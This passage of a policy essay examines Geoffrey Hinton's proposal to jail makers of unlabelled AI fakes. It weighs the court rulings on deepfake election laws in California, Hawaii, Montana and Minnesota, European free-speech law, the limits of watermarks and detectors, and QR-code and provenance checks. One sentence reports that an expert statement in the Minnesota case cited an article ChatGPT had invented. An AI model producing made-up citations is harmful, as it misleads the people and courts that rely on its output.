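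California also argued that the label would be acceptable without the size rule. Mendez disagreed, partly because the state would then require labels on satire but not on serious attempts to deceive. He contrasted this with a rule requiring labels on deceptive content in general, which is roughly what Hinton wants. Hinton's rule would therefore avoid one of the defects that led Mendez to strike down AB 2839. But it would do so by covering far more speech, including films, art and private jokes that have nothing to do with elections, which would make it harder to defend as the least restrictive option.

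The ruling stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and the two other plaintiffs, but not against others. The state appealed in September 2025. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes only arguments about the other law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove deceptive election content, so it is unclear whether the appeal also covers AB 2839.

Hawaii came closer to Hinton's idea by making a missing label a crime. Its Act 191 applied to people who recklessly distributed deceptive media despite the risk that it would harm a candidate or change votes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). A first offence carried up to 30 days in jail and a second up to a year, as the conservative magazine The Federalist reported in *In a big win for free speech, judge blocks Hawaii law* (2026).

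In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held the law unconstitutional on 30 January 2026 and repeated Mendez's line about killing the joke. The satirical website The Babylon Bee had sued together with a woman named O'Brien, who wanted to post an AI image of Hawaii's governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". According to the text of the ruling on FindLaw, she did not post it because she was unwilling to add a label or risk prosecution.

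Ellis's law in Montana has fared little better. In September 2026 a federal judge barred the state from applying it to a former legislator and a political committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). The judge thought the law was likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026).

None of these cases tested a labelling rule for all realistic fakes. They still suggest that such a rule would be less likely to survive a legal challenge, because elections give a government some of its strongest reasons to act against deception.

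An exception for obvious parody would help, and it would barely weaken Hinton's proposal, since an obvious parody fools nobody. But it is hard to decide which parodies are obvious. California first told Mendez that a voter could have mistaken Kohls's Harris video for a real one, then argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' humour. When Mendez asked whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position. A satirist facing ten years in prison would need a clearer answer. Exempting all parody would be clearer, but then anyone caught with a convincing fake could say it was a joke.

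### Minnesota's criminal law

On 10 May 2023, the day after Hinton's interview aired, Minnesota's Senate passed a bill against sexual and election deepfakes. Ahmed (2023), in *Minnesota lawmakers pass bill to criminalize people who share political and sexual deepfake images*, reported that the bill allowed up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The only senator who voted against it wanted a higher civil penalty.

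The election offence applies to anyone who spreads a deepfake without the consent of the person shown, within 90 days before an election, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. Under the 2023 text, the person spreading it did not have to know it was a deepfake if they reasonably should have known. Amendments in 2024 extended the periods covered and made convicted candidates forfeit their nomination or office.

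The law does not mention labels, but a label affected who could sue over it. Kohls challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled repost of the Harris video. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided on 9 February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls had no standing to sue. Under the law, a deepfake must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person, and his video did not qualify because he had labelled it a parody. Franson had standing because the same video without the label might well be illegal. There was evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had thought it realistic.

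Kohls's lawyers petitioned for a rehearing, objecting that the word "parody" was in the video's title but not in the video itself (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). If a title is enough, the burden on satirists is much lighter than under AB 2839, but the warning is also easier to lose, as Musk's repost showed.

The appeal judges refused to block the law because Franson, who had voted for it, had waited more than sixteen months to ask. They did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. The court denied a rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar one brought by Musk's company X, according to the lawyers' page on the case, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). According to the same page, one of the state's two expert statements arguing that free speech could not counteract deepfakes cited an article that ChatGPT had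 invented, and the trial judge excluded the statement.

X has no First Amendment ruling either. In July 2025 the court paused X's constitutional claims until the end of Kohls's appeal (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December it refused X an early judgment because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360, *X Corp. v. Ellison*). X amended its claim, and the state's attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss the amended claim too (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). Minnesota's law therefore appears to remain in force in late 2026, with its constitutionality undecided.

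Minnesota's intent requirement does little to protect satirists, because nearly everyone who publishes political satire hopes to influence voters. Requiring an intent to deceive would protect them much better, along with the teenager and the forgetful artist. But it would remove the main practical advantage of Hinton's rule, which is that a missing label is much easier to prove than a state of mind. The offence might still not survive in an American court, because Mendez, relying on *Alvarez*, held that an intent to deceive voters is not enough without harm. If prosecutors had to prove both intent and harm, they could not use the offence against fakes that damage only the general trust in video.

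### The European test

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain, France and Germany. Its article 10 protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are clearly set out in law, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and are necessary in a democratic society. Judges ask whether a restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate, taking the penalty into account. The severity of the sentence therefore matters much more than it did in California, where the law failed although nobody risked prison.

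Satire gets strong protection. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Austria for banning the display of a painting that put the photographed faces of politicians and other public figures on naked bodies in sexual poses. But nobody could have mistaken the painting for a record of real events, so the case is a stronger precedent for protecting obvious parody than for protecting convincing fakes.

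The court is especially wary of prison. In a 2004 case about two Romanian journalists who had accused local officials of corruption, it accepted that Romania could convict them but ruled that seven months in prison was disproportionate. It held that prison for press offences is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, such as hate speech or incitement to violence. The court could well accept a duty to label realistic fakes, with a modest fine and an exception for evident satire, but it would be very unlikely to accept ten years in prison for forgetting the label.

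## The practical objection: marking fakes or proving what is real

Even if the courts upheld a labelling law, it would still have to work in practice. In June 2023, the month after he proposed prison for unlabelled fakes, Hinton said he did not know whether marking every fake was technically possible.

On 31 May 2024, Hinton suggested other remedies in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. He expected a burst of fake videos just before each election, too late for anyone to refute them. According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he wanted to "inoculate" voters by showing them convincing fakes that are revealed as fake at the end. He also wanted to give people a quick way to check that a video is real.

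At a lecture in Toronto on 28 October 2024, Hinton said that for a while he had thought labelling AI material might work, but that recognising real material now seemed "more plausible", CKOM reported. Nothing in the report suggests that he had given up on criminal penalties, and someone could consistently want both a way to verify real videos and a punishment for passing off fake ones.

Hinton has continued to worry about AI fakes. In December 2024 he said that fake videos were already corrupting elections, according to the Nobel Prize website's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024).

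### What enforcement would need

Most people who make AI videos use a company's product, so the easiest way to label fakes is to have the product do it. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo put a visible mark on their videos and attached a machine-readable record of their origin, according to a press article reposted in *The Concept of Post Fact Society*. But marks of every kind can get lost in ordinary use, and people can remove them on purpose. Models that anyone can download and run at home don't have to add a mark. Someone who plans to deceive voters will prefer a tool that leaves none, so automatic marking works best on the people least likely to cause trouble.

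The platforms must then keep the mark and show it to viewers. YouTube, TikTok and others have ways to recognise AI videos but don't always tell viewers promptly, according to the same article. Nabiha Syed, who runs the Mozilla Foundation, a technology-safety nonprofit, said the social media companies "should have been prepared".

Lost labels are also a problem for prosecutors. Hinton's proposed offence is making a fake without a label, but the police usually find an unlabelled copy that may have been shared many times. The Harris parody, for example, lost its label when Elon Musk reposted it. To convict a maker, prosecutors would need the first upload or the original file. A platform can probably supply the first upload if the maker posted it publicly, but it will be much harder to find if the video began in a private chat.

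Finally, the authorities have to be able to prosecute the maker. Hinton himself has explained why they often won't be able to. In October 2025 he told the comedian Jon Stewart that countries would not work together to protect elections from AI because "they're all doing it to each other", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). He repeated the point about fake videos in particular on the podcast *StarTalk* in February 2026 (also transcribed by The Singju Post). A government that pays for fakes about a rival country's election will not hand over the people who made them.

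Police can investigate counterfeit money more easily than fake videos, because false notes have to travel physically and someone has to hand them over. Even the Ontario shops that sold "film prop money" online left a trail of parcels and card payments. A fake video can cross a border in a second, and its maker may never ask for payment.

### Why a detector can't prove guilt

If a fake carries no mark, the police might use a detector. Suppose they run one on 1,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and it classifies 95% of the fakes and 95% of the real videos correctly. It would flag 95 fakes and 45 real videos, so 32% of the flagged videos would be real. If the police charged everyone whose video it flagged, almost a third of the defendants would have filmed something that actually happened.

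The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common fakes are. If only 10 of the 1,000 videos were fake, about five flags in six would be wrong, compared with one in 20 if 500 were fake. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). Even if he is right about widely viewed content, a detector that scanned everything people upload would presumably encounter a much smaller share of fakes.

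A stricter setting would flag fewer real videos, but it would also miss more fakes. A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two detectors trained on similar examples may well misclassify the same grainy footage.

Detectors are still useful for deciding which videos to investigate. When a detector flags a video, the police could look for the project files on the suspect's computer, or for witnesses who were in the street at the time of the supposed flood. These ordinary methods can prove guilt, but they take too long for any police force to apply them to every flagged video.

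*Don't Bring an AI Detector to a Deepfake Fight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that detection will always lose to generation. Nobody can know that, but the case against convicting people based on a detector's result does not depend on it, because the detector in the example is quite good.

### Labels and belief

Labels are also less useful if people go on believing what they see. In a 2026 study in *Communications Psychology*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos, such as a fabricated confession. The videos still influenced viewers who had been explicitly warned that they were fake. A warning may still weaken a fake's influence, so this is a poor reason to abandon labels, but it does support punishing harmful fakes even when they are labelled.

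The finding is also a problem for his inoculation idea. Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’* (2024) reports that when a group of billionaire philanthropists asked how they could help, Hinton told them to pay for advertisements that would run about a month before the election. Each would show a very convincing fake of Donald Trump or Joe Biden, followed by a statement that the man had never said anything like it. When Thompson asked whether the fakes should be "not very damaging", Hinton replied that they could be moderately damaging, because they had to look like real political advertisements to convince anyone. He wanted them short so that people would watch to the end.

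Some people won't watch to the end. If Clark and Lewandowsky are right, others will watch it all and still think slightly worse of the candidate. Someone could also cut off the ending and circulate the rest, which would be a professional deepfake funded by the philanthropists.

Hinton accepted that the advertisements would make people "suspicious of more or less everything", and thought this a good thing if fakes were common. They may be. In an April 2024 survey of 2,501 Canadians by the Dais, a policy organisation at Toronto Metropolitan University, most said they had seen deepfakes online and almost a quarter said they saw them weekly, CKOM reported. These figures leave out deepfakes that people didn't notice and may include real videos they mistook for fakes. But general suspicion is also the harm that treating fakes like counterfeit money was meant to prevent. A central bank would not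 try to protect the currency by teaching shopkeepers to distrust every note unless it also gave them a way to tell which notes were good.

Partial labelling has the opposite problem, because it can make unlabelled fakes more believable. If 80 of the 100 fakes in the same 1,000 videos carry a label, only 20 of the 920 unlabelled videos are fake. That is about 2%, compared with 10% before labelling, so a sensible viewer would trust an unlabelled video more. Most viewers are better off, and the 900 honest videos are more likely to be believed. But so are the 20 unlabelled fakes, and their makers are likely to include the people who most wanted to deceive.

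### How the QR check works

Hinton credited the check to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. It has four steps:

1. A publisher, such as a political campaign, posts a video on its own website and puts a QR code that links there at the start of every copy.
2. A viewer who sees a copy elsewhere scans the code with a phone.
3. The viewer makes sure that the website really belongs to the campaign.
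4. The viewer looks for the same video on that website.

Thompson at first thought Hinton meant that a code leading to a real website was enough. Hinton corrected him, because a forger can put the same code on a fake. The code only saves the viewer the trouble of searching, and the proof comes from finding the video on the website, where only the campaign could have put it.

The advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a video looks artificial. As Hinton put it, viewers check whether a website is real instead of whether a video is real, which is easier because each web address is unique. The check also keeps working as fakes improve, since even a perfect fake of a candidate won't appear on the candidate's site.

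He thought checking an advert would take about 30 seconds. Most people scrolling through their phones won't bother, but one reporter or rival campaign that does can tell everyone else. The correction may still arrive too late if the fake appears the night before the vote.

Viewers can make mistakes at the third and fourth steps. A forger might register an address that looks almost like the campaign's, and a viewer might not notice that one sentence in a two-minute speech has changed. Viewers are safest if they ignore the copy and watch the version on the website.

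### Provenance records

A provenance record does a similar job automatically. When someone records or exports a video, the camera or editing program computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. A viewer's software then recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. If anybody has changed the file without updating the record, the two won't match. The record can also list the edits, which a QR code cannot, and it works for people who have no website.

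But the record is attached to the file, and many platforms discard such data when users upload a video. A QR code is part of the picture, so it usually survives reposting unless someone crops it out. The two methods would work well together. A campaign could sign its videos and also post them on its site.

Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told The American Prospect that political campaigns should "invest heavily" in marking their authentic videos, images and press releases, to reassure voters and reduce the risk of deepfakes.

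Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told Fortune (2025) that most legitimate media should carry provenance records, and that people should be sceptical of an image without one. He compared this to banking websites, where customers have learned to distrust a page without a secure connection. The main difficulty, he said, is that the creator has to attach the record, so attaching it must become the default.

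That default makes a large difference in the example of the 1,000 videos. Suppose that no fake carries a valid record of a real recording. If only 10% of the real videos have records, then 910 videos lack one, and 100 of those, or 11%, are fake. Since 10% of all the videos are fake, a missing record barely raises the chance that a video is fake. If 95% of the real videos have records, only 145 videos lack one, and 69% of those are fake. Scepticism is then reasonable, as Bores says, but 45 of the 145 are still real.

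Those 45 are unlikely to be a random selection. Campaigns and broadcasters have staff to handle signing. The videos without records would more often come from someone with an old phone, or from a witness who filmed police violence and removed the record to stay anonymous. The QR check would be even worse for leaked footage, because a politician filmed taking a bribe would not post the video on the official website. If voters learned to believe only videos published by the people shown in them, the politician could point to the missing code and call the video a fake.

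### Who vouches for a video

Neither method shows that a video is true. In February 2026 an American-type Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump suggested at first that the missile might have been somebody else's, and Iran released a video as evidence that it was American, CBS News reported. A QR code leading to an Iranian government website would have confirmed that Iran vouched for the video, which was already clear. People wanted to know whether the footage was genuine and what it showed. A signed record from the camera might have helped show that it was genuine, if people trusted whoever controlled the camera, but somebody would still have had to identify the missile.

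A campaign can also vouch for its own deepfake. If it posts a fake video of its opponent on its website, the QR check will correctly show that the video comes from the campaign. Voters then at least know whom to blame, and a court knows whom to summon. The check therefore works best when a forger fakes a statement by someone who publishes their own videos and is easy to look up. It does not catch the invented flood in a French river town, because the man who posted it never claimed to be anyone else.

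### Whether a law could deter people anyway

Defenders of Hinton's original proposal can reply that no criminal law catches everyone, and that the law on counterfeit money works well enough anyway. Halton, a region of more than half a million people, had 92 reports of counterfeit notes in 2025. The true number is higher because some victims never notice or report the fakes, but it is not high enough to stop people from accepting cash. The Quebec Court of Appeal's view of light sentences also suggests that penalties matter.

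The reply is right that imperfect enforcement is no reason to have no law. But penalties are not the only thing that keeps counterfeiting down. Convincing false notes are also hard to make and fairly easy to check, and neither is true of AI fakes. A law against AI fakes would therefore have to rely much more on the threat of prison, even though offenders would be less likely to be caught.

Hinton's proposal would probably deter identifiable people and businesses with something to lose, such as advertising agencies, campaign staff and ordinary users who fear arrest. Getting them to label their fakes would be a gain, but a moderate fine might well be enough for that. Ten years in prison would add little deterrence against an anonymous forger abroad who never expects to be tried.

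The LessWrong post proposes both signed recordings and legal liability for untagged AI material, so proving what is real need not replace punishment, and might even give it a better target. Unlike banknotes, videos in general have no sole issuer, but a campaign or broadcaster that signs its videos or lists them on its site becomes their issuer. Anyone who then forges its signature or sets up a copy of its website is counterfeiting in nearly the literal sense. Prosecutors could prove that offence without a detector, because the publisher can testify that the video is not its own.
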